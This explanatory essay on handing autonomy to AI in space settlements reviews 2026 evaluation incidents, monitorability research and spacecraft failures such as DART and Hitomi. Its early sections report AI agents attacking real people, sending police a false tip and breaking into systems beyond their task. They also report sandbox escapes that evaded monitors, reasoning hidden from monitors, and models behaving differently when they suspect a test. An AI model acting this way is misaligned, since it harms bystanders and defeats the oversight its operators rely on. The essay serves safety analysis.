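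AISI had a similar incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. It had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in models from other companies, although it was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

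Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder cases, including models working around a restriction to reach data that required payment. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it sent the police a false tip through the online form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general. The police system marked the tip as spam, and detectives never received it.

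This model did something that nobody had thought to prohibit, so a run-time checker with the same list of rules would have allowed it. The model was not pursuing a score through an elaborate plan.

### How long the incidents went unnoticed

The table gives the delays that the companies, investigators and police have made public. All dates are in 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | When someone noticed or stopped it | When it became public |
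|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | From 11 July | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July | 21 July |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three reported cases | April | During a review that began on 23 July | 30 July |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | 9 September |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's tests | July | Not stated | 4 August |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | About two months for detection and reporting | 9 October |

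The attack on Hugging Face was the largest of these incidents, and the company cut it off after two days. The less noticeable cases lasted much longer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows that Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's announcement, so a case from April had gone unnoticed for about three months. Police called the delay in Philadelphia "unacceptable", although the tip had done little harm.

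Incidents can go unnoticed even when they are recorded. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some others in which the model had internet access. Staff found the January case while collecting material for METR. A wider search then covered about 481 million transcripts. Software selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review found no other case as serious as the first four.

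Both organisations have since tried to shorten the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks dangerous actions as they happen and alerts a person. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, then limited internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had resumed most testing by 1 October.

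### Better behaviour and weaker monitoring

Newer models have behaved better in several tests. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, in Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used login details or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. When Anthropic recreated an impossible hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the rate for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 was about 30%.

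A low rate can still add up over a long mission. If a system had a 3.1% chance of crossing a boundary at each opportunity, and the opportunities were independent, it would have a 96% chance of crossing one at least once in 100 opportunities. At 39%, the chance would exceed 99% after ten. The improvement gives operators more time to notice and correct a fault, but it does not justify leaving the system unsupervised for decades.

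AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) examines *monitorability*, the extent to which monitors can catch an AI system doing something it should not. One common monitor is another AI model that reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

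Models can now solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved problems that AISI estimated would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had reached about six minutes at most. These figures come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

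AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

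The 3.1% and 45% figures are compatible because Anthropic's test measured how often a model would cross a boundary while doing another task, and AISI's measured how well it could escape undetected when told to try. Mythos 5.2 seems less likely than Mythos 5 to try to break out, but it is better than earlier models at avoiding this kind of monitor. If training failed to make a later model as restrained, its operators would be less likely to find out in time.

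The low rate is also hard to interpret because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and judged that, in 43% of its audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

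Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of test scenarios, suspects a test in 96% of them, and misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect one. It would then misbehave in three-quarters of the scenarios it took to be real. If its suspicions had no effect on its behavior, the figure would still be 3%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the size of this effect or even its direction.

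It is uncertain whether suspecting a test makes a model behave better or worse. A model that suspects a test of its honesty may behave better, but Mythos 5 went ahead with its attack while insisting that the targets were simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI also disagree about how much of newer models' improvement in simulations of these incidents came from better training and how much came from awareness of being tested. Both could contribute, and the published rates alone cannot separate their effects.

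### Applying the evidence to space

In the most serious incidents, the models were supposed to attack something, ran without the safeguards that companies include in released products, and could reach the open internet. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. A life-support controller would have no instruction to break into anything and might have no outside network to attack. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that such a controller would act against its operators.

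The impossible exercises are more relevant. They played a part in the Hugging Face attack, AISI's security alert and several of the Claude incidents. A construction system on Mars could easily receive an impossible task, such as completing a habitat on schedule after its only excavator has broken. It might then falsify a pressure test or take parts from the air system. Anthropic's models sometimes tried to stop their exercises, and the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abandon its task. A remote system therefore needs a way to stop and report failure, and scoring that does not favour cheating over doing so.

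Confusing reality with simulation could also be a problem in space. Engineers would probably rehearse a settlement's emergencies in simulators, as they do docking. A system with Mythos 5's fault might then treat a real loss of pressure as an exercise. The evidence that the loss was real would come from the same sensors that a simulator imitates, and there might be nobody nearby to correct the mistake.

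Within the Solar System, noticing a problem may take far longer than sending a correction. A report from Mars and a reply take at most 44 minutes, while the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. An industry that doubled every month would grow 128-fold in that time. People or monitors on site could greatly shorten the time to notice a problem, whereas faster radio links would make almost no difference. Farther out, the signal delay matters even when someone notices at once. The company cut off access about two days after the Hugging Face attack began, which is as long as it takes to receive a report from Voyager 1 and get a command back to it.

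A monitor on Mars would probably also be an AI model, and its effectiveness would depend partly on what it reads. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the earlier incidents, those that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. A settlement could give its monitor separate pressure and temperature sensors, so that it could check whether an emergency was real without relying on the controller's account.

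## What spacecraft under automated control have done

One spacecraft failed in 2005 and another in 2016, partly because the software meant to prevent an accident relied on the same mistaken data as the software that caused it. Official reports describe both failures in detail, as well as an earlier experiment in which people dealt with a fault in time. None of these spacecraft carried anything like a present-day language model, but they were real hardware operating in space while people on Earth tried to follow what was happening.

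### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999 NASA let a program called Remote Agent fly Deep Space 1, an experimental probe. In *The Remote Agent Experiment*, a talk about debugging the software from 60 million miles away, Garret (2012) calls this the first time an interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control. Operators usually send a spacecraft a timed list of commands. With Remote Agent, they could send goals instead, such as photographing certain asteroids over the next week and thrusting 90% of the time.

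Bernard, Gamble and colleagues describe the program's three parts in *Remote Agent Experiment DS1 Technology Validation Report*. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, an executive issued commands to carry it out, and a diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to work out whether each component was working properly. For the test, Remote Agent had to run the ion engine, take pictures of asteroids for navigation and cope with faults that the team would simulate.

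About 20 hours into the test, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not switched the engine off as planned. Its information about the spacecraft was correct, but a flaw in its code had left two of the executive's concurrent tasks each waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain how such a fault can arise. A task checks whether anything has happened, finds nothing and goes to sleep until the next signal. If the signal arrives in the instant between the check and the sleep, the task misses it and stays asleep. In 1997 they had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive with a *model checker*, a tool that works through every order in which events could occur, but nobody had applied it to the code that failed in flight. Over 300 hours of ordinary testing on a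 realistic test system also missed the flaw. One of the program's developers, quoted in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), said the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug.

A single command from the ground, or from the probe's own fault protection, could disable Remote Agent completely at any time. The probe was in no danger, so the team first used simple commands to collect information, then stopped the experiment and found the cause by late that afternoon. They wrote a repair, but the project's managers declined to send it because it had received too little testing. Three days later, Remote Agent ran a new six-hour test with the flaw still in place, and the experiment met all its objectives. During that test, a message went missing and the software's record of the engine's state became wrong, this time without consequences.

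### DART

In April 2005 NASA launched DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) to meet a working satellite called MUBLCOM and carry out close manoeuvres around it within 24 hours, without help from the ground. DART hit the satellite instead, and NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains how. NASA later reused the name for a probe that it deliberately crashed into an asteroid.

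DART's navigation software continually estimated the spacecraft's position and speed and compared the estimates with measurements. When the two differed too much, it discarded its estimate and restarted from the readings of the main GPS receiver. The receiver's speed readings were off by about 0.6 metres per second, so each restart led to another disagreement, and the software reset itself about every three minutes. The software also gave its own estimates too much weight for the errors to shrink. Engineers had changed that weighting shortly before launch without testing the change properly. The team had never installed the fix for the receiver's known error, and they had tested with a simulator that modelled the receiver's speed measurements as perfect.

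The bad estimates caused needless thruster firings, which used up fuel. Near the target, DART should have begun measuring its distance with a laser sensor, but the software would make this switch only if the craft passed through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres, which it missed by less than two metres. The sensor still supplied the direction of the satellite, so DART steered straight towards it without an accurate measurement of the distance. It hit the satellite at 1.5 metres per second, while its software calculated that it was 130 metres away and retreating.

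A collision-avoidance system had switched on 83 seconds earlier, but it used the same false position and speed, so it could not take effective action. The investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind have collision sensors completely independent of their main navigation sensors.

DART's operators had noticed irregularities in its navigation, then saw that its fuel was running down and the mission would end early. They could not intervene because DART could not receive commands, which its designers considered consistent with the aim of demonstrating autonomy. MUBLCOM survived the impact and went back into service, but DART met none of its 14 objectives for close manoeuvres. Two years later, according to Hobbs and colleagues, an experiment called Orbital Express autonomously met, captured and refuelled a satellite.

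### Hitomi

Japan's X-ray satellite Hitomi broke apart on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. That morning it had turned towards a distant galaxy as instructed, and then had to hold still with its solar panels facing the Sun. JAXA, the Japanese space agency, describes what went wrong in its *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016).

Hitomi measured its rotation with a sensor whose readings drifted slightly, and corrected the drift with a star tracker, a camera that works out direction from the positions of stars. After each turn, the software's estimate of the drift rose briefly until the star tracker's readings brought it back down. After one turn, the star tracker stopped giving readings almost at once, and the estimate stayed high. The software therefore calculated that the satellite was rotating at 21.7 degrees an hour when it was still. To cancel this supposed rotation, it spun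 up a wheel, which made the satellite rotate.

The star tracker soon recovered, but by then its correct readings differed from the software's estimate by more than one degree, and the designers had set the software to reject any reading that far off. A Sun sensor could have revealed that the panels were turning away from the Sun. The designers had left it out of the decision to enter safe mode because its field of view was narrow and false alarms would have reduced observing time.

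A full turn at 21.7 degrees an hour takes more than 16 hours. The slow rotation did not break anything, but it kept the satellite from shedding the momentum building up in its wheels. After about six hours the wheels reached their limit, and the software switched to an emergency mode that uses thrusters to find the Sun and stabilise the satellite.

Hitomi needed new thruster settings because it had extended a long boom a month before the accident, which changed its balance. An operator at a support company, who was calculating the settings for the first time and had no manual, left negative numbers where the software needed positive ones. A colleague should have checked the result on a simulator, but the spoken request did not make clear that this was necessary. JAXA sent the settings to the satellite on 28 February without noticing that the check was missing. The error had no effect until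 the thrusters fired 27 days later, when they made the satellite spin faster instead of slowing it down, and the solar panels broke off. JAXA calculated that the panels would fail at about 150 degrees per second, about 25,000 times the false rotation rate that the software was correcting for.

Hitomi passed over ground stations in Spain and Australia three times that morning, the first time more than four hours before the thruster firing. The radio link worked normally, and the data from each pass showed that the spacecraft was pointing the wrong way and that its temperatures were abnormal, but nobody assessed the anomaly. The designers had considered an automatic alarm for a star tracker whose readings the software kept rejecting, but decided that people on the ground could watch for this instead. The project never properly explained that duty to the people who were supposed to carry it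 out.

### Choosing rocks and planning drives on Mars

Mars rovers have used onboard software to choose scientific targets since 2009, when Opportunity began using a program called AEGIS. Scientists tell AEGIS in advance what kind of target interests them, and it selects targets and collects data without waiting for further instructions. Hobbs and colleagues report that Curiosity and Perseverance later used it to choose targets for instruments that analyse rock composition from a distance. Brown (2026) reports in *AI actually flying on spacecraft today is a narrow fix* that a rover chose laser targets with 93% accuracy.

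The scientists' criteria are a proxy objective, since nobody can write down exactly what makes a rock worth studying. But a poor choice wastes only one measurement, and the scientists can see the result and change the criteria. AEGIS resembles the orbiter that photographs empty plains, but each mistake loses much less.

Perseverance also steers itself. Its navigation software maps the ground from stereo images and finds a path around obstacles, and according to *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026), it has driven most of the rover's journey. But the software can map only nearby ground, so human drivers plan the overall route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. A poor route can end a mission, as when the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

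On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world. Engineers gave Claude information from years of earlier drives, orbital images of the terrain and slope data. Claude identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, built a path from ten-metre segments, then critiqued and revised it. It then wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

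Before sending anything to Mars, the engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. People also reviewed the route. JPL says the AI created it without input from human route planners, but Anthropic's *The first AI-planned drive on another planet* reports that the rover's drivers made minor changes. For example, they divided the route more finely in a narrow corridor between sand ripples, where they had ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen.

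Claude ran on Earth and had no control over the rover once it was moving, so NASA could correct its mistakes before the signal delay mattered. Checking plans in advance works well for a drive because the rocks stay in place, but it would be much less useful for a life-support controller, which has to react to events before anyone on Earth has seen them. Two successful drives are too few to estimate how often Claude would plan a bad route. The engineers expect its help to halve their planning time.

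### How much more to hand over

In several 2026 flights, satellites made more decisions on board. Nield's *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (2026) reports on a satellite that can recognise what is in its own pictures. Darth Sahara's *Военные США впервые передали управление спутником искусственному интеллекту прямо на орбите* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the US military let a neural network control a satellite's orientation in orbit for the first time. InnoCube's learned controller had already done this for a German university in October 2025. In August, SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026) announced a test of an "AI pilot" on a satellite in low orbit. In November, SatNews' *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026) described a satellite that plans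 its own observations.

The same month, Howell (2026) reported in *A robot just built a structure autonomously in space* that a robot had assembled part of an antenna in orbit, a skill that could help to build large telescopes there. This kind of autonomous construction does not necessarily need AI. Recognising a picture or holding a direction is a narrower task than what Remote Agent did in 1999, when it planned a schedule, carried it out and replanned after a fault.

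One reason to give spacecraft more autonomy is signal delay, which rules out steering a Mars rover from Earth. Another is limited bandwidth. A satellite that can identify which of its pictures matter doesn't have to send them all to Earth, and Brown argues that most AI now flying is a narrow fix for this problem. Autonomy can also save time. When Remote Agent needed a new plan for its second flight, it produced one on board, whereas one of its managers estimated that people on the ground would have needed days.

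The argument also applies close to Earth because of fleet size. The biggest fleets already avoid collisions largely automatically. Halliwell (2026), in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, warns that human operators will find constellations harder to manage as they grow, and asks whether the industry will let AI help.

Tremper (2026), in *AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, takes the opposite view, that AI is not yet intelligent enough to deal with the unknown and keep human travellers safe. The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because Tremper is concerned with people's lives, while Halliwell is writing about satellites without crews, where a mistake may lose a picture or a spacecraft. Tremper's assessment dates from July 2026 and could soon be outdated because models are improving fast, and it covers only AI's ability, not its goals.

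### Wrong information and wrong goals

None of the three spacecraft was pursuing a goal of its own. With correct data, DART's software would have kept its distance from the satellite, and Hitomi's would have left the wheels alone. Changing a few lines of code would have freed Remote Agent from its deadlock. Asking what a system would have done with accurate information and working code therefore seems a practical way to tell such failures from misalignment. Even with both, the misaligned Mars orbiter would keep taking thousands of sharp, useless pictures.

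Of these cases, Hitomi's written requirements came closest to a bad objective. JAXA found that they described good observing conditions in detail but contained few demands for safety and reliability. To gain observing time, engineers following them rejected the Sun sensor and set the software to recover quickly after each turn. The launch company in the earlier example neglected inspections in much the same way. In Hitomi's case, though, people made the trade-off in design meetings, and the software only carried out their rules.

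It may be harder to tell whether a more capable system failed because of false information or bad goals. Hitomi's software rejected the star tracker's readings because of a fixed one-degree limit that is visible in its design. By contrast, Anthropic had to revise its first explanation of why Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking targets it believed were simulated. If a settlement's controller misread a pressure gauge in a way that kept production going, investigators would have to find out whether the error was an accident.

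### Distance was not the main obstacle

The table compares the opportunities people had to correct each spacecraft. The delay for Deep Space 1 is calculated from the distance in the title of Garret's talk.

| Spacecraft | Signal delay, there and back | From first warning to damage | What happened on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Space 1 | About 11 minutes | No damage | Operators stopped the software the same day |
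| DART | Under a second | About three hours or more | Operators saw trouble but could not send commands |
| Hitomi | Under a second | More than four hours | Nobody assessed the abnormal data |

The only spacecraft that people corrected was by far the most distant. It had a working command link and a team watching closely, and it could wait safely while the team considered what to do. Bernard and colleagues credit much of the quick diagnosis to the detailed messages that Remote Agent sent to Earth about its own activity. The messages immediately showed that the program was still running but had stopped following its plan.

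Contact with a nearby satellite can also be intermittent, even though signals reach it quickly. Hitomi's main control station could reach the satellite only five times a day, and its last turn began just as one of those contact periods was ending. The operators had planned this timing, although they had not yet resolved several unexplained problems with the star tracker.

Correcting a spacecraft's software or settings can itself cause harm. Hitomi was destroyed by new thruster settings that people on the ground had sent without first running a simulation. Deep Space 1's managers chose to leave a rare, known bug in place rather than send a fix they had not tested enough. Good practice on a distant mission would therefore include keeping an accurate copy of the spacecraft on Earth, like the one NASA used to check Claude's routes. The copy would be hard to keep accurate if the real system continued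 to learn after launch.

DART and Hitomi also show that an emergency system needs its own source of information, and that someone has to test it in the condition in which it will be used. Run-time assurance would not have saved DART if its checker had received the same false position.

### Why a safe record is weak evidence

Automated spacecraft have also had many successes. Hobbs and colleagues list flybys of comets and asteroids by spacecraft that navigated themselves, a 370-kilogram probe that steered itself into a comet, and Perseverance's 2021 landing within five metres of its target. This record is good evidence that engineers can build reliable software for a well-understood task and that they learn from accidents.

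This record is much weaker evidence about far more capable systems, partly because a record of success covers only the conditions in which it accumulated. Remote Agent ran 3,000 times on Earth without a deadlock. If those runs had been a fair sample of what it would meet in flight, the team could have been 95% confident that a deadlock would occur in no more than about one in 1,000 runs. One occurred within the first day of the first flight. Havelund and colleagues say that testers had not anticipated the conditions under which it occurred. Replacing fixed software with a system that sets its own intermediate goals would be a far bigger change than moving from a laboratory to Deep Space 1.

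Operators have also been reluctant to give these systems much authority. Remote Agent controlled a spacecraft for about 35 hours in total. Nearly 13 years later, Garret said that no interplanetary mission had been fully autonomous since, and called the experiment a technical success but "a political disaster". A mistake by AEGIS can waste a laser shot, and Claude's routes went through a simulator and human reviewers. Decades of safe operation under such limits are weak evidence of what would happen without them.

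Like a docking network, Remote Agent could not have resisted its operators, because its models covered engines, cameras and asteroids but not the people on the ground. The command that disabled it only had to work despite bugs. Engineers who fitted the same safeguard to a far more capable system would also have to test whether the command still worked when the system knew about it and had some control over the radio.

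## What people lose when they rely on automated systems

A command that shuts down a spacecraft's software helps only if somebody can tell when to send it and can do the software's work afterwards. Deep Space 1 had a team on Earth that could do both. In an emergency, a settlement's residents would have to do both themselves, possibly after relying on the software for years. If they couldn't, they would have lost control in the passive sense.

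Reliance can weaken people in three ways. Bengio and colleagues define *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Skill loss* is the decline of an ability someone has stopped using. *Failure to learn* means never acquiring the ability because the system did the work from the start. Suppose a settlement's automated controller reports a faulty sensor when oxygen is actually falling because of a leak. A technician with automation bias replaces the sensor. One whose skills have declined suspects a leak but takes too long to seal it, and one who never learned the system doesn't know what else to check.

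Research on these effects covers ordinary mistakes, not misaligned systems. But people who miss such mistakes would probably also miss harmful actions by a misaligned controller, especially one that could alter the readings they see.

### Accepting wrong advice

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports a test of automation bias on a simulated life-support system for a remote space capsule. The researchers trained 56 engineering students to diagnose faults in its oxygen and nitrogen supplies. Three groups of 14 then worked with an automated aid, and a fourth worked without one. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly before it got one wrong. Although the researchers had warned them to check the aid's diagnoses, 18 of the 42 students who had one (43%) accepted its wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed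 the same fault.

Eleven of the 18 students who made this mistake had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation after the aid's mistake and asked what the readings had shown. Five students had looked at all the necessary readings and still accepted the wrong diagnosis, and four of them could not recall the readings correctly. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much lower. A record that a technician opened the right screens would therefore be poor evidence that anyone had really checked the controller.

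Seeing the aid make a mistake made students less likely to accept its wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Of the 44 students who had already seen a mistake, 2 accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. The first group's trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking carefully. A settlement could train people this way with a simulator that occasionally gives wrong advice.

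The size of the effect varies widely. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with a similar task, in which 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. They also describe Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Correct advice improved the pilots' decisions, but with wrong advice they did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel the aircraft behaving differently. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action as well as identifying the problem.

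People who know how AI works can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which doctors with AI training could choose whether to consult a language model that sometimes gave wrong advice. The wrong advice still misled them, according to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis.

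People can also trust a system too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the US public with West Point cadets. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups more often rejected correct advice. In a space settlement, ignoring a true warning of a leak could be as deadly as believing a false reassurance. The experiment did not test whether people notice problems that the AI fails to mention, and a quietly misaligned controller would be most likely to exploit a failure to notice them.

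### Losing a skill

Some of the best evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Sánchez reviews a 2025 Polish study of 19 doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics introduced the software and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else that changed between the periods could explain part of the fall.

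A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one growth of five millimetres or more.

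| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their apparent gain afterwards almost disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the doctors, so they showed no loss of skill and no clear gain. Some of them did fewer than 20 procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. Their odds of finding a growth after they stopped using AI were between 0.76 and 1.12 times the odds before they started, at 95% confidence. The fall in the Polish study corresponds to a ratio of 0.73, just outside that range, though the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

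Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss of skill may therefore be temporary and fade once people work without AI again. That would be much better news for a hospital than for a settlement. The settlement's residents would have to take over suddenly while still used to relying on automation, as the Polish doctors were, and they would have no time to recover their skill.

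The skill people lose may depend on which part of the job the machine does. At the end of the life-support experiment, all the students had to work without help. Those whose aid had only diagnosed faults or recommended repairs had become better at keeping the oxygen level within limits. Those whose aid had also carried out the repairs had become slightly worse at it, although they could still diagnose faults. They had also tended to omit the checks that required them to adjust the system and watch what happened.

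An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, published in 2002, had a contrasting result. Operators managed a simulated spacecraft atmosphere with software support that failed completely in 10% of trials. When it failed, operators used to the software carrying out repairs slowed down less in finding faults than those used to receiving only its advice. They had spent more time studying the faults because they didn't have to make the repairs. Manzey and colleagues point out that these operators had a fixed period in which to veto each repair, so they gained nothing by approving it quickly. Automation may do less harm to skill if operators have time to investigate faults and use that time to do so.

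### Never learning in the first place

The doctors and students in these studies had learned to work without the aid before they received it, but someone who grew up in a settlement might never have run its air system by hand.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a randomised trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those who could use a basic GPT-4 tutor scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took unaided.

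In another trial in the same review, 968 participants practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and coached them. Their skill rose by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, which is a large effect. The results of the two trials probably differ because these participants had to do the task themselves, whereas the mathematics students could let the tutor do much of it. However, the trials also taught very different skills, so the comparison does not prove this explanation.

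Easy access to AI can encourage people to let it do the work. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which participants asked for help more often when it was easier to get. Those who asked did worse than those who didn't once help was unavailable, but this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because people who were already struggling may have been more likely to ask.

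The work people produce with AI may not show what they have learned, because two people can produce the same work with AI when only one of them has learned to do it alone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and compared their records on an open practice site with their entry to supervised contests that ban AI. The results are consistent with the contests' qualifying rounds selecting programmers who used AI to add to their practice and excluding those who used it to replace practice. A space settlement would also need to test its technicians with the AI assistant switched off, as engineers can test a learned docking controller with its safety checker off.

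Light delay would hinder teaching less than it would hinder emergency help, because a lesson from Earth is just as useful when it arrives 22 minutes late. Young settlers could therefore learn from Earth, but they would have to spend many hours practising work that the software already does well, and their teachers would need an accurate, up-to-date description of the settlement's equipment.

### From 80 experts to a crew of four

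Space crews have so far depended heavily on people on the ground. In *Extreme Problem Solving II*, Parisi, McTigue and colleagues (2022) count more than 80 experts in 22 specialities who support the International Space Station around the clock. They ask how a crew of four could do the same job on the way to Mars.

Such a crew would need that expertise often. Wu, Parisi and colleagues report in *Toward Enabling Safe Earth-Independent Mission Operations* that the station had 67 urgent, safety-critical faults between 2000 and 2018. More than 65% of them occurred by the end of 2006, or about six a year while the station was new. A settlement could also have frequent faults in its first years, when its residents would have had the least time to learn how their equipment fails.

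Wu and colleagues describe how much can depend on one person's experience. Lightning struck Apollo 12 twice within a minute of launch, and alarms indicated that its power systems had failed. A flight controller recognised the jumbled data because he had happened to see the same pattern in an earlier test. He realised that only the equipment that processed the sensor signals was at fault, and the crew restored it by switching it to backup power. An AI model with access to every test record might recognise such a pattern better than any crew member, which is a strong reason to take one along.

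Parisi and colleagues examined a more complicated case from December 2013, when a pump in one of the station's two cooling loops shut down and left about half the equipment at risk of overheating. Ground controllers handled the fault and told the astronauts to carry on as normal. The controllers traced the problem to a valve that would not close properly, and astronauts replaced the pump module on a spacewalk. If this had happened on the way to Mars, with messages taking 20 minutes, the crew would have had to interpret more than 30 alarms themselves in the first half hour. If they had restarted the pump without noticing the jammed valve, the cold fluid could have frozen a heat exchanger and caused a disastrous ammonia leak.

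Working out the cause of such a fault can be risky. NASA lists several difficulties for a crew of four, including sensors that are wrong or don't cover the part that failed, and the need to disturb a system safely to learn how it responds. Students whose life-support aid was the most automated tended to omit the kinds of checks these difficulties call for.

### Testing AI assistants with crews

NASA has tried giving crews software that does some of the ground team's work. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes simulated missions in a mock deep-space habitat, where the software reduced the workload of both crew and flight controllers. On the space station, astronauts used similar tools to manage a water-quality analyser without the usual help from the ground, and succeeded 88% of the time. NASA had chosen non-critical equipment, so a mistake would not have endangered anyone.

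Researchers at Texas A&M University have tested an assistant called Daphne on life-support faults. It watches sensor data, warns of abnormal values, suggests causes and finds the repair procedure. *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a laboratory study in which 12 people with science or engineering backgrounds were each given five faults to resolve with Daphne and five without. On average they resolved 4.1 with it and 2.7 without. Their workload score on a standard NASA questionnaire was 45.5 with Daphne and 66.0 without.

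The results were less impressive in HERA, a sealed habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where crews live for weeks as if on a space mission. After the first crew of four, *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) reported that all results so far showed significant improvements. The full study had 16 people in four missions of 45 days, as described in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024). In the end, Daphne had no significant effect on how long the crews took to resolve faults, according to Texas A&M Engineering. Selva thinks this is partly because the HERA participants were more experienced and had more practice than the students in the laboratory. With so few people, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit.

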